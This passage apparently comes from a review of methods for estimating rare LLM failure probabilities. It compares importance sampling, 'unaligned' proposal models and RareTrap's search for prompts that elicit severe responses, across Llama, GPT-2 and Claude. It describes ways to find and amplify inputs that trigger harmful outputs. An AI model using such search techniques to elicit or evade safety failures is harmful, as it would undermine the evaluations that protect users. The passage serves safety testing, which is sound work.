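In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the proposal by changing the model's weights, with a penalty that grows when a few samples start to dominate the estimate. Their largest savings were for events such as the appearance of a particular token, where they could check the true probability. With 128 samples per estimate, the average 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 was still a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude).

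| Method | Probabilities tested | Measured saving over plain sampling | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | around 0.0001 | 10 to 20 times fewer runs | model weights, examples of the behaviour |
| *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* | no failure in 100 runs | up to 30 times fewer runs | a less safe version of the model |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | down to a few in 100,000 | about 1,000 judged runs instead of up to hundreds of thousands | token probabilities from two versions of the model |
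| Liu and colleagues | around 0.00001 | about 2 times fewer runs | internal activity, a harmfulness score |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.0000001 to 0.000000001 | over 800 times less computing, including training | model weights, a training signal for the event |

These savings come from different models and kinds of failure, so we can't use them to rank the methods. But Liu and colleagues compared their method with Angell and colleagues' at equal budgets. On three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples each, the best version of Liu and colleagues' method was off by 14% to 26%, and Angell and colleagues' steered proposal was off by 31% to 129%.

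Developers who can reach a model only through an API have fewer options. RareTrap, the method of Eshra and colleagues, needs only prompts and responses, but it estimates how common bad prompts are, not the p of one prompt. It starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 with the most severe responses and searches for similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe. Each round narrows the search to a set of prompts one-tenth as common. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort, three rounds led to a set in which 23% of responses reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.23, or about 0.00023. This took 3,700 evaluations. With the same number, plain sampling would have found about one such prompt. The method needs a graded score, such as length, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show which passing responses came closest to failing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models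 with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also splits a small probability into steps, and reports that importance sampling over prompts often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets, which makes the estimate zero.

Testing a whole benchmark takes many runs, even with a large saving per prompt. Testing each of Qwen's 4,923 clean AIRBench prompts 500 times would take about 2.5 million runs, more than three times as many as testing each one 150 times. Testing only the top tenth of the ranking 500 times each would take about 250,000. The developer would then have an estimate of p for each of those prompts, and could calculate the chance of a failure at any deployment volume without correcting a label.
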